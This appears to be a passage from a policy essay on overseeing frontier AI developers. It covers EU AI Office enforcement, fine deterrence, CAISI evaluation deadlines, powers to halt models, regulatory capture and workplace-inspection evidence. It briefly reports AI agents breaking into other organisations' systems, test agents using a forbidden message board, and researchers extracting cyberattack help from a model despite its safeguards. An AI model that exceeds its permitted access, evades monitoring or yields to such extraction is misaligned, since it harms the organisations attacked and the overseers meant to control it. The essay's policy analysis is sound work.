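When staff agreed to the delay, they were worried about cracks. They did not know about the cavity, a worse problem, until the postponed inspection. The cavity had been growing for years, so a December shutdown would not have prevented it, but the reactor would have run for nearly seven fewer weeks with a badly weakened lid. Officials at an AI agency could be in the same position. A warning about one fault in a sandbox may be the only sign of a larger one, which they may not discover until they stop the run and look.

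### The AI Office's first cases

The AI Office spent its first month with enforcement powers requesting information. Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August 2026, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents providers of general-purpose models in the EU, so he may have seen the letters, which were titled "Simple request for information". He describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

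The office also wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks. These requests probably took much less expertise to write than its security questions to leading developers, since an official can see at once whether a summary exists.

The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic began separately, after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Commissioner Virkkunen convened the office's panel of scientific experts on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that requests to both companies had followed. In November Uuk described further questions about how the companies had changed their safety practices since the incidents, and about reports that new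 models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited anonymous sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies, so the October headlines about an "investigation" described something less formal. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies would probably reply that the AI Act does not cover models under test, which no court has ruled on.

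Four months from new powers to a possible formal case is quick for European regulation. The Commission opened its case against X under the Digital Services Act in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. An AI case that began in January 2027 and took as long would end in January 2029. By then OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have replaced the models involved several times.

The office can require a change without first imposing a fine. Uuk reports a letter from civil-society groups that want the office to use every measure it has, including evaluating models itself and removing them from the market. If the companies' answers are incomplete, an evaluation would be the most useful next step.

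### How much does a fine deter?

For a big developer, the AI Office's maximum fine of 3% of annual worldwide turnover equals

0.03 × 365 ≈ 11 days of revenue.

The AI Act bases its maximum fine on revenue from the preceding financial year, so for a fast-growing company the fine is a smaller share of current revenue. If a developer's revenue was $20 billion last year and is $60 billion this year, the maximum fine is $600 million. The company now takes in about $164 million a day, so it would take in that amount in under four days.

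Suppose that breaking a rule lets this developer release a model three weeks early, and that the lead raises its revenue by 10% during those weeks. The gain is

0.10 × 21 × $164 million ≈ $345 million.

If the chance that the Commission detects the breach and imposes the full fine is 25%, the expected fine is $150 million, less than half the gain. The company would have a purely financial reason to obey the rule only if that chance exceeded 345/600, or about 58%. If its revenue had been $60 billion in both years, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion and a chance of about 19% would be enough.

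All these figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much the lead is worth. If half of the extra revenue went on costs, the chance of a fine needed to cancel the gain would fall from 58% to 29%. But customers who switch during those three weeks may stay. If the 10% advantage lasted 13 weeks, the extra revenue would be about $1.5 billion, and even a $600 million fine that was certain to be imposed would not cancel it. The company might also use the new model to build the next one sooner, which could be worth more than any sales.

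A slow case can expose a growing company to a larger fine. In EU competition law, the maximum fine depends on the company's turnover in the year before the decision. If courts read the AI Act the same way, a decision two years after the breach could lead to a much larger fine than a prompt decision would. But managers tend to care less about a penalty that comes years later, perhaps after they have left.

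American fines are even easier to afford. The maximum under California's SB 53, $1 million per violation, equals about nine minutes of this developer's revenue. The total could still matter if prosecutors counted many separate violations.

### When the agency misses its deadline

Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank both kept operating while officials decided what to do. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law would set a similar default by letting developers release a model if CAISI missed its deadline for evaluating it. They could deploy "without penalty" even if CAISI was late only because it was short of staff or hardware. An evaluation finished on time could recommend safeguards but could not block the release.

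Suppose CAISI has one team, each evaluation takes 20 days, and developers can sell a model 30 days after submitting it, even if the evaluation is unfinished. If four developers submit models on the same day, the team finishes the first evaluation on day 20 and would finish the second on day 40, so three of the four models can go on sale without a completed evaluation. Such a queue is quite likely because rival developers often release models close together, and a developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny could submit its model in a busy week.

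To avoid this, Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the example, an extra 30 days would let the team finish three of four evaluations. Lawmakers could also have the deadline pause whenever a developer is late in providing access or answering questions. The Food and Drug Administration also has deadlines, but a new drug does not go on sale simply because the agency misses one.

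OpenAI has a reasonable case for a deadline. Without one, an understaffed or hostile agency could keep a useful model off the market indefinitely and never have to justify a refusal. The blueprint also says that the evaluations should become compulsory only once CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. But CAISI couldn't block a release even if it finished in time, so developers would already be protected from a censor. The deadline removes the chance for officials and the public to know what the evaluators found before the model is in use.

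### The power to halt

A halt can prevent harm, while a fine comes after it. A halt can also cost a company far more than a fine. If the developer in the example earned half its revenue from one model, a 45-day suspension would cost it about $3.7 billion in sales, six times the maximum European fine. Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years after workers found the cavity. Repairs and replacement electricity cost FirstEnergy about $600 million, compared with an NRC fine of $5.45 million.

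The FRONTIER Act would limit the Commerce Secretary's power to halt a model. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a first order could be based on a preliminary determination but would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then go to court.

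The short first order partly solves the problem of proof. A brief halt does less damage if it is a mistake, so officials can reasonably act on weaker evidence. If the three-week halt in the earlier example lasted one week and cost a third as much, it would be worthwhile at a probability of about 0.7% instead of 2%, provided a week was long enough to find and fix the problem.

Daily fines would do little to enforce such an order. A fine of ten million dollars a day is about 6% of the example developer's daily revenue, so the developer could afford to disobey. The bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations would probably worry the developer's executives more.

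Anthropic has offered lawmakers a more cautious bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a report by Politico, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model. A judge could stop an administration from punishing a company it disliked, but would need time to understand the evidence. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

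Both proposals require an imminent risk of very serious harm, and by then it could be too late to stop a loss of control that develops gradually. In June 2026 OpenAI's staff knew that test agents were using a forbidden message board. Officials with the same information would have struggled to show that this was about to cause a billion dollars of damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, but they would have had good reason to pause the tests for a few days while somebody found out what the agents were doing. A law could allow a short pause like this on weaker grounds than a long suspension, but neither proposal seems to do so.

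A halt also causes problems that a fine does not. Hospitals and other businesses may depend on the model, and a rival may catch up while the developer waits. Officials who know this will hesitate to order a halt, as the NRC did. Fines are therefore still useful for clear breaches that are not urgent, such as a late incident report or a misleading answer, where stopping a model would be disproportionate.

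### Do companies fear other things more?

Large companies often say that a fine matters less to them than their reputation, the risk of lawsuits or access to a market. This is probably true for a developer that can earn back the maximum fine in four days. But these other pressures may still be too weak, and they may not work without an agency.

Concern for its reputation restrains a developer only if others find out what it has done. Khan notes that under OpenAI's blueprint a developer could ignore CAISI's advice but would have to publish the findings and its response, which might embarrass it into caution. Business customers have good reason to avoid a supplier whose agents attack other companies. But some buyers may see such an attack as evidence that the model is unusually capable, and they have few other suppliers to choose from.

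Lawsuits can cost far more than a fine, and a company must consider them even if no regulator is paying attention. They work least well against the largest dangers, because a developer worth $500 billion cannot pay for $2 trillion of damage and so has no financial reason to worry about the last $1.5 trillion. Khan also notes that liability does not undo a catastrophe, and that the blueprint does not specify what standard of care a court should apply.

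Control over market access is the most powerful of the three for models that companies sell. If the EU provided 20% of a developer's revenue, a 55-day exclusion from the EU would cost the developer as much as a fine of 11 days' worldwide revenue, and a longer exclusion would cost more. But the AI Office would have to be willing to exclude the model against the wishes of European businesses that use it and probably of the US government. Losing European sales would also do little to restrain a developer that kept its best model for internal research and had no plans to sell it.

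## Industry influence, political control and excessive caution

An agency can have the staff, information and powers to make a developer change its practices and still use them badly. The companies it supervises may win its officials over, or politicians may overrule them. Officials may also refuse anything that could get them blamed later, even if it would do far more good than harm. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. Giving a president more control over an agency, for instance, may protect it from companies' influence but make political interference easier.

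### What counts as capture?

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it works mainly to their benefit. Governments can pay companies subsidies, keep out new competitors or fix prices. Each company gains a lot from such a favour, while each member of the public loses too little to bother opposing it. Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can offer both.

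Suppose a rule costs 100 million households $5 a year each and brings five companies $100 million each. A household that spent an hour studying the rule would probably lose more than $5 worth of time. A company could spend $10 million on lobbying and still be $90 million better off.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought people alleged capture too freely. Almost every rule benefits some company, so a benefit alone is little evidence of capture. Under their stricter test, an investigator has to say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest and that the industry intended this and worked for it. They also distinguished between weak and strong capture. Under weak capture, the regulation still does some good, which is a reason to repair the agency. Under strong capture, the public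 would be better off without the regulation, and that may be a reason to abolish the agency.

### The offshore-drilling regulator

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers and began the largest marine oil spill in American history. The regulator, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and enforced safety rules. The payments came to billions of dollars a year and were one of the US government's largest sources of income apart from taxes.

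There seemed to be obvious signs that the oil industry had captured the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling. In 2008 the Interior Department's Inspector General reported that staff in the service's Denver office had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that some had used drugs or had sexual relationships with the companies' employees. A 2010 report on an office in Louisiana found that inspectors had accepted sports tickets and hunting trips, and that one had inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

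Carpenter and Moss's test gives a less simple answer. The Denver staff sold oil that the government received in place of cash and did not inspect rigs, so their behaviour is weak evidence about safety rules. The delay in requiring safety-management programmes is better evidence. In 1991 the service considered requiring every company to run one, but the industry preferred a voluntary standard, and the programme was still voluntary when the rig exploded nearly twenty years later. The service's successor made it compulsory within six months. Here an investigator can identify the public interest, a policy that fell short of it, and lobbying that helps to explain why.

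Industry pressure may not explain the service's general leniency, however. Christopher Carrigan, in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, argues that the service was largely following the priorities of elected politicians, who wanted more drilling and revenue. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Obama had announced plans to open more waters to drilling. A manager responsible for both revenue and safety could see the revenue every year but not the accidents that stricter inspection had prevented.

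The Interior Department split the service into separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety. The split removed the conflict between these tasks but did not by itself make the safety staff more competent. In 2016 GAO found that the new safety bureau's restructuring had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in its investigations and enforcement.

### How an AI agency might come to favour the industry

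No AI agency collects royalties, but CAISSI sits in the Commerce Department, whose main mission is economic growth. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have considered moving it to the departments of Energy, War or State for this reason. In a May 2026 announcement, the agency, then called CAISI, described itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing and research. It can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, so officials might soften a finding to keep access to the developer's next model, even if the company made no threat.

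Honest officials can also be lenient to protect other public goals. Many American banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule, which lets researchers compare how the two treat the same bank. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found in 2014 that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. The researchers found no sign that state examiners were hoping for jobs at the banks. Instead, state examiners seemed to give more weight to the local economy. An AI agency that wanted to preserve its country's lead over China could similarly go easy on developers.

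Companies' support for an agency is weaker evidence of capture. OpenAI has urged the administration to preserve CAISI's power, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. This looks suspicious under Stigler's theory, but a stronger CAISI might also serve the public. OpenAI's proposal to let developers release a model whenever CAISI misses its deadline deserves more suspicion. If Congress adopted it after developers lobbied for it, there would be a fair case for weak capture.

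### The order against Fable and Mythos

Elected officials are entitled to set an agency's goals and decide how much risk the public should accept. Political control becomes a problem when officials also settle technical questions with little regard for the agency's answers.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards, to a few organisations that defend computer systems. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to supply information that could help with cyberattacks. According to Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying a Politico report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials then met to decide on a response, and administration officials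 held three calls with Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. The company could not check its customers' nationality, so it cut everyone off. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later ran its own tests and found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to show how to exploit one flaw, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same.

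The administration had other reasons for concern. *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story in the Spokesman-Review, reports that officials had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, then learned that about 50 more already had it, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the telecommunications company's name. Nairametrics' *Amazon CEO's complaint triggered block on Anthropic AI models* (2026) adds that security researchers tested Amazon's claim, and that some officials thought Anthropic was unwilling to work with the government's experts. The order therefore had some basis, but much of that basis concerned trust in Anthropic rather than what the model could do.

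CAISI could have helped with the question about the model. According to Transformer, CAISI's director was reportedly briefed on the model's abilities, and the centre seems to have tested it days before the order. Those tests apparently had little influence. Transformer attributes the decision to a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and says CAISI also played a minor role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

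The Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also stops more harmless coding requests. The company says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers did think this of the old safeguards, the order is hard to justify on technical grounds. But Anthropic's account is the public's only source for their view, because the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

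Officials also had to stretch export control law, which normally covers goods, software and technical information that cross a border, because Fable's weights stayed on American servers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considers it unsettled whether remote use of a model counts as an export. The settlement also depended on goodwill. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary said Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the release of future models. A company that makes such an agreement may find it wise to stay on good terms with whoever is president.

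### Closer to the White House

The Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing in June, while the administration put a new executive order on AI into effect. Some of their colleagues saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. White House officials had already made the centre take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. A detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals, which would justify removing passages from a report but not withholding every report for months.

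In October, Reuters relayed a report that six months earlier the Commerce Secretary had invited Cairncross and the White House science adviser to help manage the centre (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In November, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally, citing two former officials who did not want to be named. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. An informal arrangement makes this harder to detect, because there may be no record of who asked for a change.

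Others think closeness could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June support them, since CAISI had the expertise but little say in the decision. Britain's experience also shows that closeness need not ruin a technical body. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and according to Transformer the institute has more influence across government than CAISI does. But UK AISI also publishes research, so outsiders can compare some of its findings with ministers' decisions. They can't do that with CAISSI while its findings stay secret, which makes closeness much riskier there.

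### Why agencies refuse too much

Officials who approve a harmful product face victims, journalists and hearings, but those who refuse a good one face less criticism because the people who would have benefited seldom know it. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. She deserved it, but reviewers don't get similar recognition for approving a useful drug a year early. In 1974 the agency's commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise approvals and, as far as he could find, none about a failure to approve.

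The bias can shrink when the people waiting for a drug are organised. AIDS patients protested outside the agency's headquarters in 1988, and the agency later created faster routes to approval for drugs against deadly diseases. Even so, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat have calculated that the usual standard of proof is far too strict for drugs against advanced pancreatic cancer, because dying patients lose little by trying a drug that doesn't work.

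Reactor licensing has a similar problem. The American company NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and received final certification in January 2023. It says that its application took more than two million hours of work and cost over $500 million. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that air pollution from coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, so replacing coal with it would save

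7.9 × 25 ≈ 200 lives a year.

The figure falls to about 20 if the reactor replaces gas. Licensing was only one reason Americans built few reactors, since construction costs and cheap gas also mattered. But regulators do not have to explain deaths from a coal plant that stayed open.

Officials made the opposite mistake at Silicon Valley Bank and the Davis-Besse reactor, where they let a dangerous operation continue. Much of the difference probably comes from whether a company needs permission to start or is already operating. Officials can avoid blame by delaying permission, but if they stop an existing operation, they have to take responsibility for the consequences. None of the AI agencies licenses models, so they are more likely to do too little. If a law required developers to get an agency's approval of a safety case before each training run, the agencies might begin to refuse too many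 runs.

The order against Fable is an exception because the model was already in use. Businesses around the world temporarily lost a tool for finding flaws in their own software. If criminals broke in through a flaw that Fable would have found, nobody would trace the damage to the order.

### Could regulation make AI more dangerous?

Some people who take the risk of human extinction seriously still oppose much AI regulation. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn makes this case through four short stories in *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*. 1a3orn does not expect every story to happen, but expects more than one of the patterns to occur if governments regulate AI heavily.

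| Story | Premises | Fit with present AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff work on the wrong problem | The law reflects old hazards; compliance comes first; the company has no spare experts for new hazards | Partial: SB 53 leaves the methods to companies |
| Small safety teams cannot get permission for experiments | Researchers need approval to use computing power; the procedures suit large, familiar companies | Poor: SB 53 requires no permit and exempts small experiments |
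| Research moves abroad | One country imposes a very strict ban; less careful countries continue; safety work on weak models proves useless later | Poor so far: Congress has not passed the bill to ban superintelligence |
| The largest companies gain a monopoly | Powerful models need a licence; open models cannot get one; customers have to buy from the leaders | Poor now, but much better under a licensing law |

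The first story is the most plausible in the near term, because so few people can do safety research. If 15 of a company's 50 safety researchers spend their time on an outdated rule, the company loses 30% of its capacity to look for new dangers. A rule that lets companies choose their own priorities avoids this, but it also lets careless companies choose badly. The last story is close to Stigler's account of how an industry uses regulation to keep out competitors. On this account, the leading developers have a reason to welcome licensing, although some of them may also believe it is necessary.

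Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, argues from the incentives of governments:

1. Politicians respond to voters within their borders, the next election and well-organised groups.
2. Most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on foreigners or future generations, so politicians will neglect it, as they have neglected debt and climate change.
3. Governments compete for military power, so they will restrict civilian AI while racing to build their own. They treated nuclear technology this way.
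4. Even a successful safety campaign can turn against its purpose. The environmental movement won a strong American law on environmental reviews, which now has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms.

He concludes that government involvement would make the worst dangers more likely and also limit the benefits.

The second premise looks weaker than it did in 2024. Tabarrok wrote then that no government was ready to regulate misaligned AI, but SB 53 now covers loss of control. A catastrophe in the next few years would also hurt present voters. The third premise has held up better, because security officials gained influence over American model testing in 2026 while the civilian centre lost it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, describes the same race but draws the opposite conclusion, that governments endanger themselves when they drop safety rules to win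 it and need stronger ones.

Tabarrok also has to show that companies would do better without regulation. One commenter asked why anybody would trust firms that care about the next quarter's profit to manage extinction risk. Tabarrok replied that owners do care about the future, because it affects what they can sell their assets for today. A farmer about to retire will not ruin the soil, since this would lower the price of the farm. But the farmer would bear most of that loss, while a company's owners would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a global catastrophe, so their share price gives them much too little reason to prevent one.

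Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts that regulatory capture is likely but still wants regulation, because he expects a worse result without it. He favours narrow rules, such as requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation have written very little about how capture could increase the danger. He also distrusts the argument that people must try something because the alternative is worse, since it can justify reckless action by people whose forecasts are wrong.

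### When delay helps

The usual complaint about regulators is that they delay useful products. People who want to slow AI down reply that if the product might kill everyone, the public needs that delay, and even a clumsy agency would do some good.

Whether this is right depends partly on the size of the danger. In the discussion under Tabarrok's post, Matthew Barnett measured the harm of a one-year pause by the roughly 0.7% of people who die each year. This optimistically assumes that AGI would otherwise soon prevent most deaths. He put the chance of catastrophe at not much more than 10%. If it is 10%, a pause would have to bring it below 9.3% to be worthwhile for people now alive. Barnett thought such a reduction plausible but doubted the explanations he had heard of how a pause would help. Kokotajlo guessed that a year's pause around the arrival of AGI would reduce the risk by at least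 ten percentage points, though neither he nor Barnett has data for these estimates.

Both were discussing a pause that slows everyone. Suppose instead that there are two developers. If the careful one builds AGI first, the chance of catastrophe is 5%, and if the careless one does, it is 20%. The careful developer has an 80% chance of being first. The overall risk is

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%.

If a rule slows both equally, and both use the time to cut their risk by a quarter, the total falls to 6%. Now suppose the rule slows only the careful developer and halves its chance of being first. It still uses the time well, but the overall risk rises to

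0.4 × 3.75% + 0.6 × 20% = 13.5%.

The figures are invented, but they show that delay can be harmful even if everyone agrees that AGI is dangerous. Harm is more likely with voluntary commitments, because the companies that accept them tend to be the more cautious ones. It can also happen under a law that officials do not enforce, or one that covers developers who are more careful than their foreign rivals.

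Rules can also hold back safety research. Suppose AGI is five years away and a law delays it by one year but cuts safety researchers' output by 20% throughout. They would then do 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 years' worth of work before AGI arrives, compared with 5 without the law. The delay increases the total only if the cut is smaller than one-sixth. Some safety research may also need very capable models, so an extra year without them could be worth less than a year with them.

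The case for delay is therefore strongest for rules that apply to every leading developer, don't restrict safety experiments and can be enforced by a capable agency. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to build that capacity now while avoiding overregulation in the short term. This would reduce the harm from badly designed early rules, but it might leave a government without a law when it needs one.

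### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Evidence from central banking gives fairly good support for fixed terms for an agency's leaders, which CAISSI's directors don't have. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Countries that dislike inflation may be more willing to create independent banks, so independence may not explain the whole difference. Fixed terms also protect leaders only if the courts uphold them. In May 2025 the US Supreme Court let President Trump remove members of two federal boards while their lawsuits continued, although it suggested that the Federal Reserve was different.

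The evidence for separate funding is mixed. Fees can free an agency from annual budget fights, but the companies that pay them may gain influence in return. The FDA negotiates its drug-review fees and deadlines with the companies that pay them. Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The agency disputed some of their data, and they made corrections but maintained their conclusion. An AI agency would be safer with a fee that Congress fixed in advance and that did not depend on how quickly the agency approved anything.

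The evidence for publishing findings comes mostly from individual cases. Reports by GAO and inspectors general showed outsiders how officials had made their decisions about Davis-Besse and offshore drilling. However, the reports appeared after the damage, and the 2008 report on the Denver office did not lead to stricter drilling rules before the explosion. Officials could still overrule CAISI, but a law could prevent them from doing so secretly by requiring the centre to publish each assessment within a fixed time, with dangerous technical details removed, and to record any instruction to change it.

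The argument for dividing an agency's functions is strong, but the results have been weaker. The offshore-drilling regulator had clearly conflicting tasks, and its safety work remained flawed for years after they were separated. Separating CAISI from a department that promotes industry would help only if the new body had enough experts and the legal right to see unreleased models.

These safeguards do little about excessive caution, and a fixed term can protect an official who refuses approval too often. Congress tried a different approach in 2024, when it told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to state in its mission that licensing should be efficient and should not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. Reactor projects take so long that no one will know for years whether this changed what the staff approve.

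## What inspections have been shown to change

Even if an agency avoids these failings and its inspectors do their work well, the companies they visit may change little. The best evidence on this comes from workplace safety, where regulators have sometimes chosen at random which companies to inspect.

### Random inspections in California

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit a workplace just after an accident or a complaint. Such workplaces tend to have lasting safety problems, so a researcher who compared them with uninspected ones might conclude that inspections cause injuries. Comparing each workplace with its own past can instead make inspections look too effective, because injury rates usually fall soon after a sudden rise, whether or not an inspector comes. Selecting workplaces at random avoids both problems because the choice doesn't depend on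 their recent accidents or complaints.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace-safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 that Cal/OSHA had not chosen, matching each inspected workplace with the one closest in size in the same industry and region. All belonged to single-site firms with at least ten employees.

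The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that employers must keep, because an inspection gives nobody a new reason to file a claim. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order companies to fill them, so a visit can raise the number of recorded injuries. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) gave an extreme example from the late 1980s. After the federal regulator fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, the injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported more than doubled.

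Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms compared with the controls, and injury costs fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs), so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed the businesses. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls. Employment, payroll and sales showed no significant change. But the sales estimate was imprecise, compatible with anything from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%, so the researchers could not rule out a modest loss.

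The US Department of Labor reviewed the paper and rated its causal evidence as only "moderate". Cal/OSHA chose firms at random, but the researchers didn't know the full list it had chosen from, so they had to build their control group by matching. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms they visited. The department still thinks inspections explain at least part of the improvement, because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

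### A larger federal trial

The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to select workplaces for inspection from among those with injury rates two to four times the national average. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the trial's funder, describes a sample of 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work fell by 4% at the workplaces inspectors visited, or about 0.8 injuries per inspection over four years. If inspections had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, so Arnold Ventures calls the result "highly suggestive" but not yet strong evidence.

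*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates a larger effect for the federal programme, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The difference is probably partly because the lower estimate does not correct for inspections in the control group. Inspectors visited 24% of the unselected workplaces within the next three years, which makes inspections look less effective than they are. The paper also calculates that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would help most.

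An inspection therefore seems to reduce injuries at a dangerous workplace by between 4% and 9% for several years. This gain is modest but inexpensive. Each federal inspection cost the regulator about $3,400, or roughly $4,250 per serious injury avoided even on the lower estimate of the reduction. Levine points out that such comparisons leave out any effect on employers who improve because they fear a visit, so the inspection system as a whole may prevent more injuries than these figures show.

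### Plants that had to write plans

AI laws such as California's SB 53 rely more on companies' own plans than on inspections. The closest test of that approach comes from 14 American states that required manufacturers to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Massachusetts adopted its law in 1989, after companies negotiated with campaigners who seemed likely to win bans on some chemicals (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006).

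Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 plants, some of which were legally required to plan. Those plants cut their releases of toxic chemicals by more than the others and were more likely to reduce pollution at source, for example by changing a process so that it produced less waste. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds of toxic chemicals, citing a companion study by Bennear. This figure does not show how large the cut was as a share of the plants' releases.

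The Massachusetts law did not make plants follow their plans, so any effect is interesting. Coglianese and Nash suggest that managers often miss changes that would save money and reduce pollution because looking for them takes time, and that managers adopt the ones that save money once a law makes them look. A developer that had to review its own controls might similarly find inexpensive improvements, such as switching on monitors it already has, but it would be less likely to decide to abandon a profitable release. Several experts at a Harvard conference on these laws doubted that planning alone would lead companies to make large investments or change their business strategy.

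They also disagreed that researchers should look for results straight away. Some expected the benefits to grow, because new information takes time to reach designers and may matter only when a company builds its next product. It is also plausible that the benefits shrink, since a plant may find its easiest savings in the first plan and very little in the fifth.

The plants supplied the pollution data themselves, which is a weakness. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report from the research project that produced Bennear's paper, estimates that up to 40% of the apparent fall in pollution in Massachusetts could come from reporting thresholds. If a plant must report a chemical only when it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year, cutting its use from 10,500 to 9,500 pounds removes its releases from the records, although it may pollute almost as much as before.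 SB 53's narrow definition of a reportable incident creates a similar problem, because reports could fall while the number of escapes stays the same.

Voluntary programmes have a weaker record. More than 300 metal-finishing firms joined one that the US Environmental Protection Agency launched in 1998, but many of the large improvements they had made since 1992 came before the programme existed. Across several studies, Coglianese and Nash conclude, the effects of such strategies range from clearly positive to nonexistent.

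One explanation for this range is that managers' commitment matters more than the plan. Robert Kagan and his collaborators studied pulp and paper mills in four countries and sorted their managers into five types, from "true believers" to "environmental laggards". Mills with committed managers polluted less, but those managers are also more likely to set up a good planning system, so it is hard to tell whether the commitment or the system reduces pollution. If it is mainly the commitment, a law that makes every company write a plan will improve results at only some of them.

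### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a completed safety case, the kind of structured argument that OpenAI now wants developers to write before training. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team drew up the safety case, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of an inquiry commissioned by the defence secretary.

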